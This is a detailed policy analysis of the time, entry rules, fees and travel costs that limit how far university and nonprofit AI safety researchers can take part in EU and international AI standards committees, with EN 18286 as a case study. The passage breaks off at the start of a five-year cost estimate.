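# Costs and incentives for academic and nonprofit AI safety researchers in standards committees

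## How AI standards are drafted and who takes part

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for a product, process or organisation. Engineers have written standards for more than a century, mostly for physical goods such as toys and medical devices. Since 2018, an international committee has also been writing them for artificial intelligence (AI), on subjects such as how a company should manage an AI system's risks or how to assess a neural network's robustness.

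In principle, anyone with relevant expertise can join the committees that draft these texts, including AI safety researchers at universities and nonprofits. Experts or their employers usually pay the costs of taking part. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that, as a result, most participants come from large multinational companies that can keep experienced teams on the work, while experts from universities, nonprofits and small firms struggle to keep contributing effectively.

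Who drafts AI standards matters most in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states in general terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The people who draft those standards therefore influence what the law will mean in practice.

### Committees and national bodies

SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, set up its European counterpart, JTC 21, in June 2021. JTC 21 drafts standards in five working groups, which are small groups of experts. The committee's official scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, covers new standards that support EU law and the possible adoption of SC 42 texts.

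The adoption route gives SC 42 a good deal of influence in Europe. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that more than a third of the standards under way in JTC 21 in late 2024 had high or very high similarity to international ones. A researcher who joins only the European committee may therefore arrive after SC 42 has settled the structure and definitions.

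The members of JTC 21 and SC 42 are national standards bodies, not individuals, and an expert normally joins through one of these bodies, such as DIN in Germany, AFNOR in France or BSI in the United Kingdom. Each country has a mirror committee, a national group that follows the work, agrees the country's position and nominates experts. For a planned JTC 21 report on how the AI Act standards relate to one another, for instance, DIN lists a German joint committee on AI as the responsible national group and JTC 21's first working group as the responsible European one. A single national committee can serve both the European and international levels. Luxembourg's gives its members access to both JTC 21 and SC 42, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from ILNAS, the country's standards body.

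Experts in a working group speak for themselves or their employers and argue about wording until they reach consensus. Countries vote on the drafts through their national bodies, and a head of delegation at a plenary meeting must keep to the position the mirror committee reached. Liaison organisations and Annex III organisations can take part without going through a country, but they cannot vote. The EU funds the four Annex III organisations, named after an annex to its standardisation regulation, to speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms.

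The national principle suits multinationals, which can join mirror committees in several countries and make the same case in each, whereas a university or nonprofit can usually join only one. One long-standing participant, speaking anonymously, told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that experts from one company had defended each other's comments while representing different countries.

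### From proposal to publication

EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, has now completed every stage of the standards process, and its history shows who acts at each one.

A project begins as a proposal for a new work item, which the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC have to register. The European Commission requests the standards that support EU law. In May 2023 it asked the two organisations for AI standards in ten areas, including quality management, and it amended the request in 2025. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for a JTC 21 task group, reported that on 30 September 2025 the boards stopped registering proposals without a direct link to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry, so a safety researcher could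 not have opened a project on a topic without that link in the meantime.

Next, a working group writes the working draft. Members send in contributions, an editor maintains the text, and a convenor determines when the group has reached consensus. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the work often starts with a blank page and an open call, which lets a company that already has an internal policy shape the draft from the start.

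The dispute over EN 18286 was about whether to draft it from scratch. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large US technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing SC 42 management standard that a Microsoft employee had edited. Opponents replied that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with organisations and their processes, while the Act deals with products. Corporate Europe Observatory estimates that the dispute caused a delay of over a year. In February 2026, the European Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said it had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because the standard uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

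When the draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. National bodies make it available and vote on it, and any stakeholder in a CEN or CENELEC country may comment without belonging to the national body, according to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Most outsiders first see the text at this stage. EN 18286 was the first of the requested standards to reach public enquiry, which closed on 22 January 2026. The Commission has said that it will check each requested standard for eligibility before the enquiry starts, because it cannot use a draft that does not match the Act, however many countries approve it.

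During comment resolution, which comes next, the working group discusses the proposed changes one by one and accepts or rejects them. Anyone who commented from outside depends on someone in the room to defend their point. There can be many comments, and working groups also review comments on earlier drafts. In late 2025, the group responsible for the risk management standard was finishing a review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on a draft that had not yet reached public enquiry.

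Under the ordinary rules, the national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard. SC 42 follows a similar sequence and sends a committee draft to the national bodies before the ballot on the draft international standard.

In October 2025 the European boards shortened the process for the delayed AI standards by allowing publication without a formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive, which makes the enquiry the last ballot in those cases. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the boards had also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The working groups would still see these drafts for information and final comments, but anyone who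 had not joined by then had missed the chance to take part in the small group, where participation was most productive.

### Harmonised standards and the AI Act

Most standards are voluntary, and ignoring one has no direct legal consequence. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, but a provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write these standards at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies once the Commission is satisfied with a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may prove compliance by other means, but following the standard is the easiest way, and Corporate Europe Observatory expects most of them to do so.

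The Commission cannot rewrite the technical content. It sends officials to JTC 21 as non-voting observers (seven were registered at the time of its reply to the Ombudsman), and it can refuse to cite a text that falls short. Member states and the European Parliament can object after citation. If the committee fails to deliver, the Commission may write its own "common specifications", though it said in the same reply that it was not then planning to. These checks work mainly by rejecting or delaying a weak standard. The experts who draft the standard still choose which test to require and how demanding to make it.

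EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal in November 2026 as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

Delay in the other standards has already led the EU to postpone the Act's high-risk rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to tie the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. The resulting amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

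These standards concern high-risk systems. The Act relies first on a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which are the large models behind chatbots and the subject of much AI safety research. A safety researcher in JTC 21 therefore works mainly on how companies test, document and oversee AI in particular uses, and only indirectly on the most capable models.

### Who sits in JTC 21

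CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so outsiders have had to estimate its makeup. Corporate Europe Observatory compiled 143 names by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", adding people whom others' posts clearly described as involved, and finding a few more through conference and speaker profiles. Corporations employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the sample. Academia and think tanks accounted for 23 people (16%) and civil society for 13 (9%). The other 29 were in none of these groups.

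The sample relies on what people say about themselves online. Its makers acknowledge this weakness but see no reason to expect a bias between groups. It may be biased, however, since a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does. The sample was also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January 2025, put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If everyone missing from a list of 200 had come from outside business, the share of companies and consultancies would have been 39%. But the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards that need industry's input. It added that experts from civil society were clearly more numerous than for other safety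 regulations.

A year later the Commission gave a different account, telling the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which a representative of ETUC chairs, had launched among participants in March 2025. The reply contains no response rate or breakdown by group, and the results are on a platform that only committee participants can open. The Commission also said in the reply that it held no official statistics on the question.

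The two counts may conflict less than they seem to, depending on how each classified consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with the companies because they need not disclose whose interest they are paid to represent. If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants describe themselves as independent, the same committee could produce both results. Without the 24 consultants, only 54 of the 143 people in the LinkedIn sample, or 38%, worked for corporations. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire on it. Companies and the consultants who may work for them were probably a majority at the start of 2025, but nobody has published figures good enough to show whether this has changed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), of 27 November, has kept the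 secrecy of the process in dispute.

Estimates of the committee's size have meanwhile grown. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives a figure of more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. About 200 people registered for the plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. ETUC's newsletter lists three of the Annex III organisations there, along with several nonprofits, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the equality network Equinet. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, also sent people, who attended as members of their national delegations.

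Countries hold the votes, so the membership of their mirror committees also matters, and some national bodies publish it. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Academics and researchers made up 18% of the French committee and about a fifth of the British one. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and had two of the 89 members of the British one.

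Membership is also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee, speaking anonymously, estimated that about twenty people kept track of it and at most five wrote the standards. India's records for SC 42 also suggest that few people are active. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* opens with four people in the working group on foundational standards. One had confirmed that he would contribute, two had not responded further after stating an interest, and the fourth had asked to leave. With so few active drafters, one more regular participant could matter more than the percentages suggest, if someone pays for their time.

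## The time that drafting takes

No standards body publishes records of the hours experts spend on drafting, so estimates rely on participants' accounts. Experts spend time in meetings and on reading and commenting between them. A project runs for years, often longer than a research contract or a grant. Experts also need to attend regularly, because one who misses a meeting loses standing in the group and may lose track of the argument. A researcher with enough hours in total can still drop out when a contract ends or when lectures clash with the meetings.

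### What participants report

The most detailed figures come from *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. It draws on interviews in spring 2022 with seven people, most of them members of JTC 21's working groups. The interviewer found most of the seven through news articles, websites and LinkedIn, and most of the experts whose names were public declined to talk. The seven were one university professor, three people from industry (including employees of Huawei and Ernst & Young) and three who spoke for consumers or trade unions.

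Two of the seven, David Filip of Huawei and Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC, said that a European or international standard generally takes two to five years, and closer to five in a new area such as AI. The monthly figure comes only from Saint-Aubin, who found that each standard requires two to ten hours a month for meetings, comments and reading. The early stages take less time, and comment resolution takes close to ten hours.

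The timeline of EN 18286, the quality management standard, fits the range of years. The European Commission requested the standard in May 2023 and announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox dates the reference to November. By either date, the standard had taken about three and a half years from the request, and JTC 21 had begun preliminary work before the request.

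The range of hours may be too low for the AI Act standards. Saint-Aubin gave it when JTC 21 had barely started and the Commission had not yet finalised its request. Even at five minutes each, the more than 400 reconsideration requests on the risk management draft would take over 33 hours to discuss.

Plenary meetings take up more time for members of national delegations. JTC 21 met for four days in Stavanger in May 2025 (CADE, *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, 2025) and for another four in Copenhagen in November. SC 42 met for five days in Sydney in October. Someone who attended all three would have spent 13 working days, or 104 hours, in plenaries. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could go to Sydney, so they reported on the meeting from its documents.

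The civil society representatives whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed considered it essential to attend all or nearly all of a working group's meetings. Saint-Aubin advised joining during the early, less critical stages, because the other experts disregard a newcomer who appears only when important decisions are due. Mary Towers of the Trades Union Congress, the British union federation, said that missing one meeting can leave an inexperienced representative confused about the proposal under discussion. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the Annex III organisation for consumers, said that national consumer groups had lost good standing under their national body's rules by missing meetings, and that their contributions were then disregarded.

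The institute also held an online workshop in June 2022 for organisations outside JTC 21 with expertise relevant to the Act. It polled the European ones on whether they could give the time that a harmonised standard usually takes. Most were certain that they could not, one was unsure, and none was certain that it could. In response to an open question, they also named time most often as a barrier. But fewer than half of the 25 people present answered the polls, so this result comes from a dozen organisations at most.

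### The High-Level Forum survey

A larger survey found the same complaint across standards work in general. It came from a workstream of the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which the European Commission created in 2022 to bring industry, governments, standards bodies and civil society together on priorities. The workstream was examining who can take part at national level. Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, drafted three questionnaires, which the workstream sent out in October 2023 and kept open for ten weeks. SBS published the results (SBS, 2024).

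The workstream's survey received 210 valid responses: 161 from national stakeholders, 35 from national standards bodies and 14 from governments. The workstream also held 20 interviews in spring 2024. Only nine of the 161 stakeholders were universities or research centres, compared with 28 large companies, so the survey provides little evidence about academics in particular. It also did not single out AI.

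SBS identified a lack of resources (money, time and staff) as the main obstacle to taking a more active part. In the separately published annexes (SBS, 2024), 47 of 104 organisations that already took part in standards work chose lack of time or too many meetings as an obstacle, 33 chose the complexity of the process and 30 chose lack of influence, while 27 saw no obstacle. The question went only to participants, so the answers leave out organisations that lack of time had kept away altogether.

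It is less clear whether organisations lack time because they lack money. SBS concluded from the interviews and written comments that the main barrier is financial, and that public funding could largely solve the problems of time and staff. However, many of the people who said so stand to receive that funding. The questionnaire's list of obstacles also left out money, so respondents couldn't rank it against time. In another question, about how organisations took part or why they did not, 29 of 149 chose a lack of human resources and 16 chose a lack of financial resources.

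Some organisations lack time for committee work because they lack money. One respondent wrote that their organisation belonged to a committee but was inactive because it could not afford to allocate anyone's time. A grant would let that organisation hire someone. It would do less for a professor whose knowledge the committee needs and whose week is already full, unless the university used the money to release the professor from other duties.

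### What the hours add up to

One standard takes between 48 hours, at two hours a month for two years, and 600 hours, at ten hours a month for five years. The higher figure is an upper limit, because the work approaches ten hours a month only during comment resolution. A more realistic five-year project within Saint-Aubin's range would take two hours a month for the first four years and ten hours a month in the last, for a total of 216 hours.

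| | Low | Middle | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Hours a month for each standard | 2 | 2, then 10 in the last year | 10 |
| Total for one standard | 48 | 216 | 600 |
| Total for five standards at once | 240 | 1,080 | 3,000 |
| Busiest year with five standards | 120 | 600 | 600 |

One standard takes at most 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, which most researchers could probably fit in. But the AI Act divides its subject among many standards, and a safety researcher would have reason to follow several. The drafts that ETUC listed in November 2025 include separate standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. SC 42 was writing another on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The busiest stages of these five standards may coincide.

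What five standards would displace depends on the researcher's job. The following figures assume a working year of 1,600 hours.

A postdoc on a two-year contract would spend between 240 and 1,200 hours drafting the standards, or about two to nine months of the contract. That would leave less time for the research they need to get their next job. The contract would probably end before the standards were finished, and the next employer might not want them to continue the work.

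A professor with a permanent post can stay on a committee for five years. If research takes up 40% of the job, or 640 hours a year, working on five standards for two hours a month each would take about a fifth of that time. At ten hours a month each, it would take almost all of it. Sending a doctoral student instead would save the professor's time, but the student would have to earn the other experts' trust from the beginning.

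In a nonprofit with four staff, the same work takes between 2% and 9% of their combined time. The seat is hard to rotate because the work needs continuity, so one person would have to do all of it, giving up nearly two days a week of other work in the busiest year.

A part-time participant cannot cover every AI standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute judged that an organisation would probably need more than one full-time expert to take an active part in all the AI standards relevant to its mission. ETUC's newsletter lists about 15 documents in progress in JTC 21. Following them all would take between 30 and 150 hours a month on Saint-Aubin's range, and a full-time month is about 133 hours, so JTC 21 alone would require more than one full-time expert only near the top of that range. SC 42 is larger, with 48 standards under development in July 2026 by ILNAS's count. Following all of those would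 take between 96 and 480 hours a month, or up to three and a half full-time posts, though many concern purely technical subjects that a safety organisation could ignore.

Organisations can divide the work so that each person spends less time on it. ETUC's representatives attend the meetings and send documents to national trade unionists, and Towers comments when she has time. One person can then follow the drafting throughout while others each contribute a few hours of expertise. This works only if the others have those hours and want to spend them this way. ANEC tried something similar when it asked a coalition of 15 civil society groups that specialise in AI policy how to reword ambiguous legal requirements, but none of the groups replied.

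### Why companies can spare the hours

Company experts are busy too, so a shortage of time could explain the makeup of the committees only if some groups felt it more than others. One national standards body told the High-Level Forum's workstream that industry is limited more by people than by money. Companies of every size complained about the time, but all the micro-enterprises that answered the question named it as an obstacle. SBS found that the share tended to fall as companies grew, though it remained significant.

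A large company that sends an expert to a standards committee pays the expert's salary during the meetings. In return, it may get early knowledge of what the rules will require and a standard that matches its existing practice, which would lower its compliance costs. A university or nonprofit pays for the same hours, but most of the benefit goes to the public. Its expert still has to do their other work, often in the evening.

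Some governments add to the difference by subsidizing companies' participation. France's research tax credit, which is open to companies of all sizes, covers part of the cost of employees' time in official standards meetings. Two respondents to the survey put such tax relief at 30% of the cost. France also exempts public universities and research institutions from participation fees, but the exemption does not cover researchers' time.

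The micro-enterprises weaken the claim that lack of time excludes independent participants in particular, because they have a commercial interest in the result and still cannot find the hours. The survey included at most nine of them, so their unanimity is weak evidence, but it suggests that a commercial interest is not enough without staff to spare. Small nonprofits have the same difficulty, so lack of time excludes small organisations of all kinds. A large university could release one of its thousands of staff, but it is excluded mainly because nobody there gains enough from the work to pay for it. A company whose products the standard will cover has more reason to pay.

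Shorter or fewer meetings would help everyone, including the companies. In the survey question on the most effective improvements, online access to all relevant meetings was the most popular answer, chosen by 64 of 144 organisations. Online access would save travel time, but not the time spent reading and commenting. Paying for researchers' hours would reduce the companies' advantage more directly, provided that the payment lasts as long as the project.

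### The acceleration of late 2025

In autumn 2025, the European boards paused unrelated proposals, shortened the route to publication and asked for a small group to finish six delayed drafts. They were working to the law's original timetable. According to slides in a Council of the EU document, the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, and the first standards were expected in the third or fourth quarter of that year. The reasons given in the slides for the delay are the technical complexity of the subject, the time consensus takes and the large number of experts new to drafting standards.

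Under the new accelerated procedure, when a standard skips the formal vote, CEN-CENELEC will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard, not the one about to appear. Commenting at the enquiry had been the least time-consuming way for a busy researcher to take part, since it requires a few days of reading and no attendance at meetings, but those comments may now have no effect on the first edition.

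Several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Some of the key people involved also objected, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary and that they had consulted the Annex III organisations. The chair of JTC 21 then wrote an implementation plan to take the experts' concerns into account, according to ETUC.

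By late 2026 the measures had had little visible effect in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to receive a reference there, but its working group had agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, the day the boards began the meeting at which they adopted the package. The new drafting group therefore cannot have sped up that standard, although the shorter route to publication may have. None of the six delayed drafts had a reference when the Commission announced the one for EN 18286. Some may have been further along than this suggests, because CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard before the Commission cites it. Meanwhile, the EU had postponed the high-risk rules, which removed the deadline that had made the work urgent.

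Faster drafting has some advantages for independent participants. An 18-month project, unlike a five-year one, fits inside a postdoc's contract or a two-year grant. A few respondents to the High-Level Forum's survey also said they were discouraged from taking part because the process moves slowly compared with the technology. If a small group writes the draft, the other members of the working group have fewer meetings to attend.

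Part-time participants usually run out of hours each month, however, and shortening the schedule makes that worse. If the 216-hour project in the table had to finish in one year, it would take 18 hours a month. A full-time participant could work the extra hours, but a researcher with ten hours to spare would keep up with little more than half of the work, miss meetings and lose standing as a result. Holding fewer meetings avoids this only by moving the decisions into the small drafting group, whose members are the experts who already had the time.

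Several drafts are also in progress at once. JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen began on 18 November 2025, the same day that a three-month ballot was due to open on the logging standard. The enquiry on EN 18286 was already under way, and another, on the competence of AI ethicists, ran until 11 December. A committee draft on computer vision and a ballot on the robustness of neural networks were due in November, and working drafts on datasets and on bias were due in December. The risk management group was still going through its requests. A company with several experts could give each of these texts to a different person, but a professor near the end of term would have had to choose one or two.

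The acceleration probably hurts people who fit standards work around another job, but it may help an independent participant who can work on it full time for a year or two. Both will have a better chance to join when work starts on the next versions. CEN-CENELEC expects JTC 21 to begin preparing them immediately after the first editions are published, starting with the comments those editions left aside. A researcher who joins then would be there for the early stage, when the work takes the fewest hours and new members have time to earn the others' trust.

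## Entry rules, fees and travel

A researcher who has the time for committee work still needs a committee that will admit them and someone to pay for their place on it. Entry rules exclude organisations of the wrong type or from the wrong country, however much money they have. Fees are a barrier only to those who cannot pay, and several national bodies waive them for universities.

### Routes into a committee

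The usual route into standards committees is through a national standards body. This route is open to all interested parties, according to *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a study that ECOS, the environmental Annex III organisation, led for the High-Level Forum. But each national body has its own rules for nominating experts.

INCITS, which develops information technology standards in the United States, runs the country's mirror committee for SC 42. Participation is open, but INCITS's *Organization, Policies and Procedures* (2021) allows only organisations domiciled in the US, American government bodies, and US citizens or permanent residents to help set the US position. A foreign company can qualify through an American branch. A foreign postdoc can represent a US university, but would lose the right to take part on leaving the university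 unless they had permanent residence.

A new member attends its first meeting without a vote and gains one by attending either of the next two. If it later misses two out of three successive meetings, INCITS sends a warning, and if it also misses the next one, it loses its vote but can keep attending as an adviser. Each university has one vote, as does each company, so two researchers at the same university who disagree have to settle on a single position.

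INCITS also requires a consultant who wants a vote to declare that the money for the work does not come from an existing voting member or an organisation ineligible for membership. This stops a company from buying a second vote. A self-employed safety researcher could also lose their vote under this rule if a foundation outside the US pays them and INCITS classes them as a consultant.

At the time of the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 workshop, an organisation needed members in at least four countries to become a liaison with CEN-CENELEC. Fewer than a quarter of the relevant organisations in the Institute's poll met that requirement, though the poll was tiny. The rule excludes universities of any size and nonprofits whose members are all in one country, but a European federation of nonprofits could qualify. CEN and CENELEC updated their guide to cooperation with outside organisations in January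 2024, so a federation should check the current threshold before applying.

SC 42 follows the ISO and IEC rules. The liaison route is for international and regional organisations, and ECOS describes the procedure under the 2023 edition. An organisation applies separately to each committee or subcommittee, whose national members vote on the request. The rules set no deadline for voting on an application, and applicants have sometimes waited so long that they risked missing important rounds of comments.

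Some ISO and IEC committees have rejected liaison requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS, even though all three have a guaranteed place in European standards work. In January 2025, across all subjects, SBS had 38 liaisons with ISO and one with IEC, while ETUC had 14 with ISO and none with IEC. ECOS does not break down the reasons for the rejections, but it suggests that national bodies could improve the odds by voting in favour instead of abstaining. This implies that some requests fail because members are indifferent rather than opposed. A new AI safety nonprofit, unknown to most national members, might be rejected for the same reason.

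Annex III organisations have much stronger rights in Europe. They can join any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group without applying, and their experts have the same rights as other experts in working groups. They cannot vote on drafts, but they can record a formal opinion at the enquiry or the final vote.

To qualify as an Annex III organisation, a group needs mandates from national organisations in at least two-thirds of EU member states, which means 18 of the 27. None of the organisations in the workshop poll met this requirement. A safety nonprofit with 18 mandates would still have to represent one of the four interests that the law recognises, which do not include AI safety or research. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed widening the categories and increasing the funding to match. Until that happens, a researcher can at most lend expertise to one of the four existing organisations.

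These rights also apply only within Europe. When ISO or IEC leads the work on a text that Europe will adopt, an Annex III organisation can comment during the European enquiry but cannot attend the international meeting where the comments are resolved. This matters because, according to ECOS, about 40% of the European standards cited in support of EU law are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC texts.

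A single university or a nonprofit in one country can therefore realistically get its own seat only through the national body. The cost of that seat depends on the country.

### What a seat costs

On 1 January 2025, DIN introduced a new fee system, FINA25, which charges by the number of committee seats one person holds. One or two seats cost €1,350 a year, three to five cost €2,700, and the scale rises to €16,200 for 15 or more. *FINA25* (Wernicke, 2024), a set of slides by the DIN department head who led the project, lists the fee adopted in November 2023 for one or two seats as €1,320 net. A nonprofit that cannot reclaim VAT may therefore pay more.

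An expert nominated to a CEN or ISO group needs a seat on the German mirror committee. DIN charges for that seat but not separately for the nomination. People who have no vote or who only receive documents generally pay too. The fee system covers DIN's internal standards committees, and the groups it charges for include joint committees, the type DIN uses for its work on AI.

Other European bodies charge no fee to some or all independent participants. SBS reported in 2024 that the Austrian, Irish and Cypriot bodies let all stakeholders join technical committees for free, while AFNOR and Danish Standards did so for academia and societal groups. A safety nonprofit in France or Denmark would probably count as one of these, though it should ask which. SBS's examples do not include BSI, so a British researcher should ask BSI about its terms before assuming that a seat is free.

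The American fee is higher, at $2,275 a year in 2024 for each INCITS technical committee, including access to the international work that the committee mirrors. According to INCITS's *Membership Info*, the fee covers an organisation's principal representative and any number of alternates. A large company can therefore register a whole team for the same fee that a university pays to send one professor, although the team has only one vote. All four officers listed on INCITS's *AI* page in 2024 came from companies, including Google, Microsoft and Accenture.

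The 2008 fees listed in a memo from INCITS (2007) included $1,200 for a committee. The fee rose by about 4% a year from then to 2024, and two more years at that rate would bring it to nearly $2,460 in 2026. That figure is an extrapolation. For comparison, INCITS also has a newer committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's origin and materials. INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists a current price of $2,500 for academic bodies and nonprofits with a social or environmental purpose, and $5,000 or $8,500 for companies, depending on their revenue.

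| National group | Date of terms | Public university | Private nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIN, one or two seats | 2026 | Free | €1,350 a year unless another exemption applies |
| AFNOR and Danish Standards | 2024 | Free | Free for societal groups |
| Austrian, Irish and Cypriot bodies | 2024 | Free | Free |
| INCITS, AI committee | 2024 | $2,275 a year before any waiver | $2,275 a year before any waiver |
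| INCITS, product passport committee | 2026 | $2,500 a year before any waiver | $2,500 a year before any waiver |

INCITS can waive the fee in full or in part. Under its 2021 procedures, an organisation applies in writing and documents its need. The secretariat makes a recommendation to the president of the Information Technology Industry Council, the technology trade association that runs INCITS, and the president decides. Only the applicant learns the result. This protects applicants that want to keep their finances private, but it also means nonprofits cannot find out how often similar organisations have succeeded.

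A draft revision of these procedures was open for comment until 2 January 2026, according to INCITS's *Announcements*, so the details may have changed since. The product passport committee, at least, still invites waiver requests on its fee page, so it is worth an American university asking about a waiver before it rules out the AI committee on cost.

Waivers and discounts help only people who know about them. In the High-Level Forum survey, 35% of national stakeholders did not know of anything their national body did to promote access. SBS found that most national bodies' contact with stakeholders was passive, through websites, press releases and social media. A safety researcher who has never read a standards body's website would be unlikely to hear that they could join a committee without paying a fee.

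### Two applicants in Berlin

Suppose a professor at a public university and a researcher at a private nonprofit, both in Berlin, each apply for a seat on the German AI committee. They have similar expertise, and neither has a product to sell.

The professor pays nothing, because Wernicke's slides list an exemption for public-sector experts that expressly includes staff of universities and universities of applied sciences. The slides also list research institutions constituted under public law as exempt. The nonprofit is probably a registered association or a nonprofit company, both of which are private-law bodies, so the exemptions as worded don't cover it, even if it only does research. Its charitable tax status doesn't change this.

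DIN's current website refers more loosely to "public research institutions", without mentioning public law. The difference matters because the Max Planck Society, one of Germany's main publicly funded research organisations, is a registered association, so under a strict reading of the slides its institutes would have to pay. If DIN exempts them anyway, it must be considering an institution's funding as well as its legal form. A nonprofit funded mainly by government grants could then ask for the same treatment, though one funded by philanthropic donations would have a weaker case.

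The nonprofit could try DIN's other exemptions, but most of them fit badly:

- DIN exempts non-commercial end consumers. A group that represents people affected by AI systems might qualify, but a research organisation that tests models would have to stretch the term.
- A guest awaiting admission pays nothing, but only until the committee admits them. This is useful for finding out whether the work is worth doing.
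- An expert whom another DIN standards committee has authorised does not pay again, which helps only someone who already has a place there.
- Steering and advisory bodies are free, but they do not write standards.

DIN membership is another way to avoid the fee. Member companies with up to 2,000 employees get one expert's first one or two seats free, and member associations get the same discount for two experts. But members pay a separate membership fee, so joining just for the discount would save the nonprofit money only if DIN accepted it and membership cost less than €1,350 a year.

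A university affiliation would probably be the best way for a nonprofit researcher to avoid DIN's fee. The exemption depends on which organisation authorises the expert, so a researcher with a part-time university post could ask the university to authorise them. If it agreed, the researcher would sit on the committee as the university's expert, not the nonprofit's. A nonprofit that wants its own name on the membership list may prefer to pay the €1,350.

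DIN currently exempts a well-funded university from fees but charges a nonprofit with four staff. It could remove this difference by also exempting charitable research organisations under private law. It would probably lose only a little income, because few such organisations take part.

### Travel to plenary meetings

How much a participant needs to travel depends on the role they want. Someone who drafts text and attends meetings online may not need to travel at all, but only 57% of the national bodies that answered the High-Level Forum survey offered online or hybrid meetings, according to SBS. A member of a national delegation has more reason to travel, because delegations meet one another at plenaries such as those in Stavanger, Copenhagen and Sydney in 2025.

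DIN's budgets for committee secretariats give a rough idea of the cost of a trip. In Wernicke's worked examples, a subcommittee with one in-person meeting a year has a travel budget of €810, and a technical committee with one such meeting has €2,000. These amounts are for DIN staff, but an expert going to the same meeting would have similar travel and hotel costs. Reasonable assumptions are €1,500 for a four-day plenary in Europe and €4,000 for a five-day meeting on another continent, though a short-notice flight from Berlin to Sydney could easily push the second figure higher.

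On these assumptions, two European plenaries a year cost €3,000, more than twice the DIN fee for one or two seats. Adding one meeting overseas brings the total to €7,000. A professor who is exempt from the fee still has to find this money, and the university may have no budget line for a trip to Stavanger, particularly if it does not produce a conference paper.

A company employee at the same meeting has the same flight and hotel costs, but the employer can treat the trip as a business expense. A delegate who stays at home saves the money but may miss the dinner conversations where people find out which compromises the others would accept. It is hard to know how much influence the delegate loses this way, but national bodies already run hybrid meetings, which suggests that at least part of the work does not depend on attending in person.

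### Costs over five years

The following figures assume that a mid-career researcher in Germany costs the employer €60 an hour, including all employment costs, or €96,000 for a working year of 1,600 hours. A senior professor would cost more. DIN charges much more than €60 for its own staff. In Wernicke's four examples, an hour of secretariat time comes to between €143 and €159 after subtracting travel, catering and translation from the totals.

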